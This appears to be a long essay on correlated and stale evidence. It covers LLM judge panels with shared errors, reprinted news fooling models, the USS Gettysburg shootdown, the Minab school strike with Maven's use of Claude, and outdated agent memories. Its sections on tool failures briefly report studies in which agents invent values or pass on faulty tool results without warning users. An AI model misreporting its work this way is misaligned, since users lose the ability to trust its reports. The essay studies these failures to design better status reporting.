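People often check an AI model's answer by asking it again or by polling several models. Asking the same model again adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most strongly correlated ratings, ten ratings were worth 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were worth only 1.123.

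Different models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

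The chance figures are based on the assumption that a model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. On some questions, one wrong option is especially likely to be picked, and two models with nothing in common may both pick it. Shared training is therefore not the only possible explanation for two models giving the same wrong answer.

Accuracy complicates such comparisons in another way. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement alone proves nothing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured only the agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce, as a share of the most there could be:

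$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Among 130 models, this similarity score was higher between more capable models, even those from different developers. When nine models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions, all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%.

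*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of AI models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and a third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

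Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. The table gives results for 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Independent votes the panel is worth | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
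| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models came from rival companies, yet their votes were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent votes. They were still the most accurate panel, so the effective number of votes is a poor guide to choosing a panel. It shows how much confidence to add when the judges agree. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the frontier models (GPT, Claude and Grok) were less accurate, and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against their 68.0%.

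Ignoring the correlation can also produce false findings. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five open-weight models, then repeatedly drew panels of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of responses was significantly better. On one type of question, 28% of the panels gave a significant result only when the test treated every vote as independent.

### Reprints that look like witnesses

An agent that searches the web faces a problem like the one with Curveball, because many pages may repeat one report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many articles' near-copies were not in the sample. Most matches came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication.

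They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing to go on except the reports. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
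| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models counted reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so it apparently responded to the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. It followed the note but discounted the reprints too much, since three reprints are worth as much as one report and it had accepted 64% of single reports. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Newer models may handle such notes better.

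Repetition doesn't always matter. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), models that answered questions from one retrieved document performed about as well when given up to five copies of it. One document may have been enough to determine the answer, as one report was for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Metales and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles the rule about reporting tracks. A program groups articles that copy one another and shows the model only the earliest in each group. In a test with 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from around 60% to 9%. It also reduced acceptance of true claims by 2.4 or 10 percentage points, depending on the model.

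Simply counting the groups, with no model to judge the claims, worked badly. The program recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

and every missed copy looked like a second source. A liar can therefore defeat the count by sending more copies.

Rewording is harder to detect. Comparing texts caught none of the articles a language model had rewritten. A second program, which checked how many of the names, dates and figures in a report were new, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a common source, because journalists usually add details. Curveball's reports would probably have passed as independent too, since he kept supplying new details.

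### When agreement still counts

Correlated sources can still be informative. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. Independent judges would have been right on nearly all of those 319.

A rough calculation for two models gives a similar result. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as for GPT, Claude and Grok, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Kim's first leaderboard. An answer they agree on is then right 90% of the time. The figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a second opinion from a similar model is useful, though it should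 count for less than an independent one.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Two models that pick the same option out of three may have made the same mistake, but two that arrive at the same six-digit number are unlikely to both be wrong unless they share a specific error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a panel's accuracy improves as its members' errors become less correlated, because wrong answers then scatter and the right one stands out. How often a single model's repeated answers agree can also be a good guide to whether the answer is right, even where a mixed panel would be more accurate.

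Separate records can provide better confirmation than another model's opinion. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a program looked up citations in several databases to find invented ones. It wrongly flagged 73% of genuine citations when it flagged any that were missing from even one database. This fell to 5% when it flagged only citations missing from all of them, evidently because the databases' gaps only partly overlapped. The stricter rule missed some citations with altered details, but checking for contradictions between the citation and the database entry caught most of them.

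An agent can also look at the reasons behind the answers instead of counting the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that merges equivalent lines of reasoning and then examines the points where the remaining ones diverge. A correct answer can then win even if most agents make the same mistake. This works only if someone can check the disputed step. The wall in the satellite pictures was a disputed point that could be checked, and Curveball could not explain it when CIA interviewers finally questioned him in March 2004.

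## USS Gettysburg, 2024: failed inputs that the crew took for working ones

Early on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed just behind another Super Hornet. The equipment on Gettysburg had failed to show friendly jets as friendly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was faulty. Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, whose crew acted in 1988 on an IFF reply that the airliner had never sent.

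The Navy released its 152-page command investigation, with many redactions, in December 2025. The fullest published accounts of it are in the defence press.

### From the strike to the launch

Gettysburg commanded the air defence of the carrier's strike group but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had rejoined three days earlier and took no part in planning the group's first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels attacking ships in the area.

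According to a Marine Corps Times timeline, apparently in UTC, the strikes began at around 17:00 on 21 December, and Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders assigned more of the jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

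The jets then headed back to the carrier. At about the same time, the watch changed in Gettysburg's combat information center, the room where the crew directs combat, and the cruiser's helicopter came in to land. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. Sailors on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two Super Hornets were still in the air. The cruiser's screens labeled them "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

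Gettysburg fired at the first jet at 23:25 and at the second about a minute later. (Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) labels 23:25 as local time, but that would put the launch on the wrong date.) The first pilot thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards him. The second crew lit the afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

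The strike group's lawyer saw evidence of the mistake almost at once. At 23:25 the lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, others called for a ceasefire, but their calls were either not heard or ignored.

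Both missiles had left the ship about one minute into the five-minute delay. An order in that first minute might have stopped the second launch. After that, the delay mainly endangered the third aircraft. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in before the second shot.

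### What was wrong with the equipment

Four sources that could have helped the crew recognise the jets had problems that night.

Link 16 also carries each aircraft's own report of its position and identity. By the newspaper's timeline, the link had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, so the long outage can't directly explain the "unknown" labels. But the investigators listed a problem with these position reports among the ship's deficiencies, so the jets' reports may not have reached the crew's screens even with the link up.

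IFF failed intermittently and in several ways. Sailors described displays that showed old replies, missing replies in Mode 5 (an encrypted military mode) and "spiral tracks". They also said that IFF did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements and build common tracks. That last fault can leave a jet's track without an identity even when the jet answers correctly and the ship receives the answer, because the system has not attached the reply to the track. Vincennes also had an association failure, but there the crew attached a reply to the wrong track. Defense-Aerospace reports that Gettysburg's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, citing an unnamed account of the investigation.

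The third source was the ship's main radar. Gettysburg had to reduce the radar's coverage while the helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The fourth was an E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead. It could have given an independent view, but its radar was malfunctioning.

The published parts of the investigation don't show which of these faults caused the jets to lose their friendly label, but they do show that the crew had other evidence. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared as unknown despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly, though it does not list those data points. The new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

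### What silence is worth

A missing IFF reply is evidence of an enemy only to the extent that a friend would have answered. Suppose that friends are nine times as likely as enemies in the sky around the carrier, that enemies never answer, and that a working IFF misses 2% of friends. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the query by the ratio of the two chances of silence:

$$\text{odds of a friend} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{0.02}{1} = 0.18$$

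These odds mean that silence from a working IFF cuts the chance of a friend from 90% to 15%. If the IFF is broken, friends are as silent as enemies, so the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the chance of a friend is still 90%.

The operator sees the same thing in both cases. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will conclude that the aircraft is probably hostile, and its reasoning will be correct apart from that one belief.

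Trusting a second failed input makes this much worse. Suppose a working Link 16 fails to show a friendly jet's position report 5% of the time. If the crew believes that both systems are working and that they fail independently, the odds that the jet is friendly fall to 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.009, a probability of less than 1%. If both systems are actually broken, the probability is still 90%.

Usually a crew will not know for certain whether the system is up. If $q$ is the chance that the IFF is down, a friend stays silent whenever it is down and 2% of the time when it is not, so

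$$\text{odds of a friend} = 9 \times \left[q + 0.02(1-q)\right]$$

| Chance that the IFF is down | Chance that a silent aircraft is a friend |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

Most of the change happens near the top of the table. A one-in-ten chance of a fault is enough to make a silent aircraft more likely to be a friend than an enemy. That would have been a reasonable estimate on Gettysburg. If the figure of 11 breakdowns a day is right, and each disabled the IFF for 13 minutes, it would have been down about a tenth of the time.

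A run of missing replies should also make a crew suspect its own receiver. If the chance that the IFF is down starts at 10%, one silent aircraft raises it to 48%, two to 89% and three to 99%. With three silent aircraft, the chance that any given one is a friend is back up to 89%. This calculation treats the aircraft as independent of one another, but missiles tend to arrive in groups, so during an attack three silent contacts might well be three missiles.

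The figures of 9 to 1 and 2% are only illustrations, and even a 90% chance that the contact is friendly doesn't settle whether to fire, because an anti-ship missile can kill far more people than a jet carries. But at those odds the missing reply gives no reason to fire, and the crew has to look for other evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had also received no reply to its IFF query.

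### The Navy's explanation and the 55 million dollars

The Navy's public summary omits the faulty equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little training with the strike group, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up, and continuing to speak up, when you see a mistake. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but a few paragraphs later lists the malfunctions in the IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

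Navy officers were more open with reporters. TWZ quotes one as saying the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Another said the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet.

There is still a good case for the Navy's version. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the shootdown. As far as anyone has reported, the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed did not come from an equipment fault, and it did as much damage as the IFF failure. If a crew thinks only one contact in ten is a friend, learning that the IFF is down will not change that estimate. A fault found across the fleet also cannot fully explain what happened on one ship. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and Business Insider calls this the most serious friendly-fire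 incident of the Red Sea battle.

The ship's time apart from the carrier is also consistent with this account. The strike group had planned to sail together for ten days before the deployment but got only two, because there were too few tankers to refuel the ships. One strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration".

But the comparison with other ships is weaker than it looks. Gettysburg may have had worse equipment than most, since the Navy had noticed "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. Few other crews are likely to have faced returning jets and a missile attack on the same night with so many inputs degraded. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might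 misidentify them. He also thought that the crew was inadequately trained and that the order to fire was inappropriate.

Backup also depends on someone knowing there is a problem to speak up about. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is fair for anyone who knew about the faults, but it is harder to apply to a sailor who had just come on watch and had not heard of them.

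Several sailors knew that the IFF failed often, and Link 16 had been degraded for weeks, but nobody told the people who were about to interpret a missing IFF reply. Better habits at the change of watch would have passed on this warning, which would not have been needed that night with better software. The investigators held the captain responsible partly because he was able to understand and mitigate both the equipment's condition and the crew's lack of proficiency, and they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had himself failed to assess the combined risk from equipment and training.

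The $55 million went toward fixing Aegis deficiencies across the fleet, so it does not measure how much the faults contributed to the incident. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, so it evidently acted on both explanations, though its public summary gives only one.

### Aircraft lost in 2026

Less is known about the American jets lost to friendly fire in the war with Iran. CENTCOM attributed the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences and said it was investigating the cause. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down, citing three people familiar with the first accounts. TWZ found this plausible from the damage to one jet but could not confirm it (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service still listed the jets as friendly-fire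 losses in September (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026). On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026). A US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026), but it remains unclear whether they hit it. As of 7 December the military had not released its full findings (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026). No published inquiry has established whether IFF, data links, radar or human judgement failed in either case, so neither can count as a fusion failure yet.

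### When a tool returns nothing

An AI agent has to make the same inference whenever a search comes back empty. Suppose the haulage firm's agent searches the road authority's notices for a temporary weight limit on the bridge and gets an empty list. If one bridge in ten has such a notice, and a working search finds 95% of them, an empty list from a working search cuts the chance of a limit from 10% to 0.6%. If the search service was down and its software returned an empty list by default, the chance is still 10%, but the agent can't tell the two cases apart from the list alone.

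Sethi and colleagues found that agents asked for values such as account balances cope better with a failure that the tool announces than with one that looks like a success. That result is better evidence about agents inventing values than about agents treating "nothing found" as "nothing there", because every account has a balance and an agent can hardly report that there isn't one. In a search for notices, however, "There is no temporary limit" is a natural answer to an empty list. When that answer is wrong, it is hard to catch, because the agent has only reported what the tool returned and a program that looks for invented figures would find none.

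The citation checker in *HALLMARK* made this mistake when it treated a citation as invented because a single database lacked it, and it wrongly flagged most genuine citations. Flagging only the citations missing from every database helped because the databases had different gaps, so an agent gains little from a second search tool that queries the same index.

A timeout should be the easiest case, since the agent can at least detect that no answer has arrived. Kaynar and colleagues found that retrying often fixes a timeout. Retrying does not complete partial data, so software that returns an empty list in both cases hides both the fault and which remedy would work.

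Agents don't always tell the user about a faulty tool result, so the user also has to judge what it means when an agent raises no problem. In Kraishan's trials with altered tool results, agents raised no problem with 73.2% of sound results, 41.2% of plausible wrong values and 8.7% of error messages. Suppose that one tool result in ten is faulty. If the faults come with error messages, a result that the agent raises no problem with has a 1.3% chance of being faulty. If the faults are plausible wrong values, the chance is still 5.9%.

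Even that assumes that agents report every problem they notice. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, only 4.2% of answers that contained a false value came with a warning. If one answer in ten contains a false value, the absence of a warning lowers the chance from 10% to 9.6% at best, so the user learns almost nothing from it. Newer models may warn more often, but the user would need to know how often before inferring anything from a missing warning.

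### Reporting the status of every input

The remedy is for each input to report its condition along with its data. On a warship, this would split the label "unknown" in two. One label would mean that a working IFF had queried the aircraft and got no reply, which is a reason for suspicion. The other would mean that the ship had no working IFF, so the crew would need other evidence to identify the aircraft.

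A common way to do this is a heartbeat, a short message that a source sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report. If the heartbeats stop, the receiver knows that the silence comes from the equipment. Each reading also needs the time at which the source took it. Otherwise a display that has frozen on old IFF replies looks like one that is working. (An input can also work perfectly and deliver outdated information, as happened before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.)

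Heartbeats would not have caught every fault on Gettysburg. When IFF replies don't match the shared tracks, the receiver and the track network may both be healthy and report no problem, because the fault lies between them. To find it, the crew has to test the whole chain, from the query to the label on the operator's screen, using an aircraft it already knows is friendly.

Testing the IFF on a known friend is quick. A working IFF misses 2% of friends, so if the chance of a fault was 10% beforehand, one missing reply from a known friend raises that chance to 85%, and a second raises it to 99.6%. A missing reply from an unidentified aircraft raises it only to 48%, because that aircraft might be an enemy. Gettysburg's own helicopter was landing shortly before the launch and would have made a convenient test if its transponder was on. But one successful reply is weak evidence against an intermittent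 fault, so the crew would have to keep repeating the test.

In an AI agent, the software that runs the tool should write the status, because the model receives only what that software passes on. A useful status for an empty search would state whether the search finished, failed, timed out or never ran, which records it covered, and how recent they were. "Searched 212 notices, updated at 06:00 today, none for this bridge" supports the conclusion that there is no temporary limit, but "No answer after 30 seconds" does not.

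There is some evidence that this works. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write OK or FAILED, which nearly eliminated dishonest answers, but the reliability scores that Yang and colleagues attached to search results had little effect. The difference may be that a false search result gave the model a plausible value to copy, and a low score was only a warning against using it, whereas a failed retrieval leaves no value to copy. A model that has written "FAILED" would also have to contradict itself to supply one.

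The model can't always judge the status correctly. It can see a gap where a value is hidden, but an empty list from a failed search service looks like a valid result, so the model could mistakenly write "OK". The software can check for this as the ship's crew would, by searching for a notice known to exist. If the search doesn't return that notice, the software should mark the other empty results as failures too.

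A stricter design would stop the agent from answering "none" unless every relevant search had finished and passed its test. The firm would then get more "could not check" answers, and someone would have to phone the road authority. That is little extra work when a 40-tonne lorry may be heading for a bridge limited to 18 tonnes. The rule would cause more difficulty on a cruiser with missiles in the air, where a crew that hears "IFF down" still has to decide quickly what the contact is. On Gettysburg, the crew next needed to ask the carrier whether all the jets had landed.

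## The Minab school strike, 2026: a correction that never reached the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Whereas the crew of Gettysburg had relied on failing equipment, the planners of this strike relied on an outdated database entry. It still listed the building as part of the naval compound next door, although the school had been separate from the compound for about ten years.

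### What is established

Nobody has published a complete list of the dead. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan account, gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the Iranian state media figure as 168 people, but KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives it as at least 168 children plus 14 teachers, or 182. Either state media changed its figure or somebody applied it to the wrong group.

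The number of missiles is also uncertain. Crust News reports two, while Just Security describes three strikes.

There is less doubt about who fired. Officials told several news organisations in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. According to KSL, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had built the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which is more consistent with a mislabelled target than with a stray missile. It also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejected the mission's report and has not directly accepted responsibility.

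The Pentagon's full investigation is an administrative inquiry that can lead to disciplinary action (Al-Monitor, 2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that by October the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The report apparently remains unpublished, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, and different outlets may have spoken to the same ones.

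### How the label outlasted the base

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the Revolutionary Guard's naval base in one compound. In pictures from 2016, a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. A conflict test would have flagged the disagreement between the note and the database entry if one system had held both.

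Later reviews didn't correct the entry either. According to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised the concern. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not historically been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may be one reason. A former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a target in the database may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it.

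The planners' imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up. If both dates are right, the outdated pictures already showed the fence, and the "military" label was older than the pictures used to check it. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military unless they compared the picture with an earlier one. Earlier pictures were easy to get. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images from the past 25 years, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

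Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab places these alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, which was the right tool for a warning. However, the alerts showed only that the information was old, whereas the analyst's note, which was in the wrong tool, described the problem.

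An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, is the program the American military uses to merge its data on targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that in the Iran war it collected radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data and combined them into a "common operating picture". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action. It therefore merges data as a radar tracker does, and also does some of the planning that follows.

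The military has used parts of this technology for years. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the United States first said publicly in February 2024 that Maven had helped identify targets for particular strikes. At the time, Central Command's chief technology officer said the military was using computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, to find possible threats.

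Maven also contains Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. No reliable source shows that Claude or any other AI model chose the school.

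### Whether AI was to blame

There is a strong case that human error explains the label. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that people select in advance and keep on a list. AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets. The compound had been in the database for well over a decade, so the label was older than Claude.

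Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can search far more material than human analysts can. That is plausible but untested. A program can compare a database entry with a map and flag a disagreement, and some targeting experts now want this check. But a program that merges the database with other sources may pass on the database's wrong label, and Maven did not prevent this strike.

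Critics of automation mostly argue instead that the software produced targets faster than people could check them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, warned of overreliance on machine outputs, but also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

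A rough calculation supports Shanahan's second point. If comparing a building's label with recent pictures and public maps takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for 63 analysts. Even 13,000 targets would take about 160 people one working week. The real candidate list was presumably longer, and some sites may need more than half an hour. But thousands of people work on these lists, the building had been on one for years, and the United States chose when to attack, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for this error than for one about a target that appears in the middle of a war.

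Speed may still have mattered indirectly. Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Albergotti. Once planning is that fast, checking becomes the slowest step, and commanders are more tempted to skip it. Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them, so software may have moved an old entry up the first day's list. Nobody has shown that this happened with the school.

Officials have confirmed little of this. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished findings list flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI as causes. If that is accurate, it is the best evidence so far that AI contributed. But without the report, it is unclear whether "overreliance" means that people trusted a target Maven had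 recommended or only that they trusted its display of an old entry.

### How a tracker treats old evidence

A radar tracker starts to discount an observation within seconds. Suppose it knows an airliner's position to within $\sigma_0$ and its speed to within $\sigma_v$, and then receives no more detections. After a time $t$, the variance of the predicted position along the flight path is

$$\sigma^2(t) = \sigma_0^2 + \sigma_v^2\,t^2$$

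If the aircraft may also turn or accelerate, the variance grows even faster. The table uses a starting error of 0.2 km and a speed error of 5 metres a second. The last column shows the weight the tracker gives its old track when a new reading, also with an error of 0.2 km, arrives.

| Time since last detection | Error of the prediction | Weight of the old track |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.21 km | 48% |
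| 1 minute | 0.36 km | 24% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 km | 0.4% |

In practice the tracker would have deleted the track long before ten minutes, because it counts missed sweeps. The formula automatically discounts the old position, so nobody has to remember to do it.

A building stays where it is, so what ages is the label. If a fraction $c$ of buildings changes use each year, the chance that a correct label has stayed correct for $t$ years is

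$$P(\text{unchanged}) = (1-c)^t$$

Suppose $c$ is 1%. The chance that an entry is still correct is then 93% after seven years and 88% after thirteen. An entry that old still looks fairly reliable, which may be why nobody hurried to recheck it. But among 1,000 seven-year-old entries, about 68 would be wrong. Few of those buildings would have become schools, though one would be enough to put a school on the target list.

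The formula can also be used to set an expiry date for each label. To keep at least a 95% chance that a label was still right, the military would have to recheck each building every five years. A shop or restaurant might need checking every few months, and a bridge's permanent weight limit much less often. A database that marks every entry "valid" hides these differences.

### Agents with old memories

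AI agents' records go out of date in the same way. The haulage firm's agent might save "limit: 44 tonnes" in its memory in March and use the note in November, after the road authority has lowered the limit. It might also search the web and find pages from both months.

A model may not use a newer fact even when it has it. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *HoH*, from facts that had changed over time. They found that outdated passages made models' answers less accurate even when the retrieved material also contained the current information.

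In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) gave models and memory systems long lists of numbered facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones, and told them that the later entry counted. Every system in the main test scored below 10% on questions that required combining several of these facts. A reasoning model did far better on short lists, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the latest version of each fact in a long list. Current models are stronger and may do much better.

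Language models sometimes give dates too much weight. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues added made-up publication dates to search passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. The models ranked passages higher when they had recent dates. This shifted the average date of the top ten results forward by up to 4.78 years and moved single passages by as many as 95 places. When two passages were equally relevant, adding dates reversed a model's preference in up to 25% of cases on average. The effect was weaker in larger models but present in all of them.

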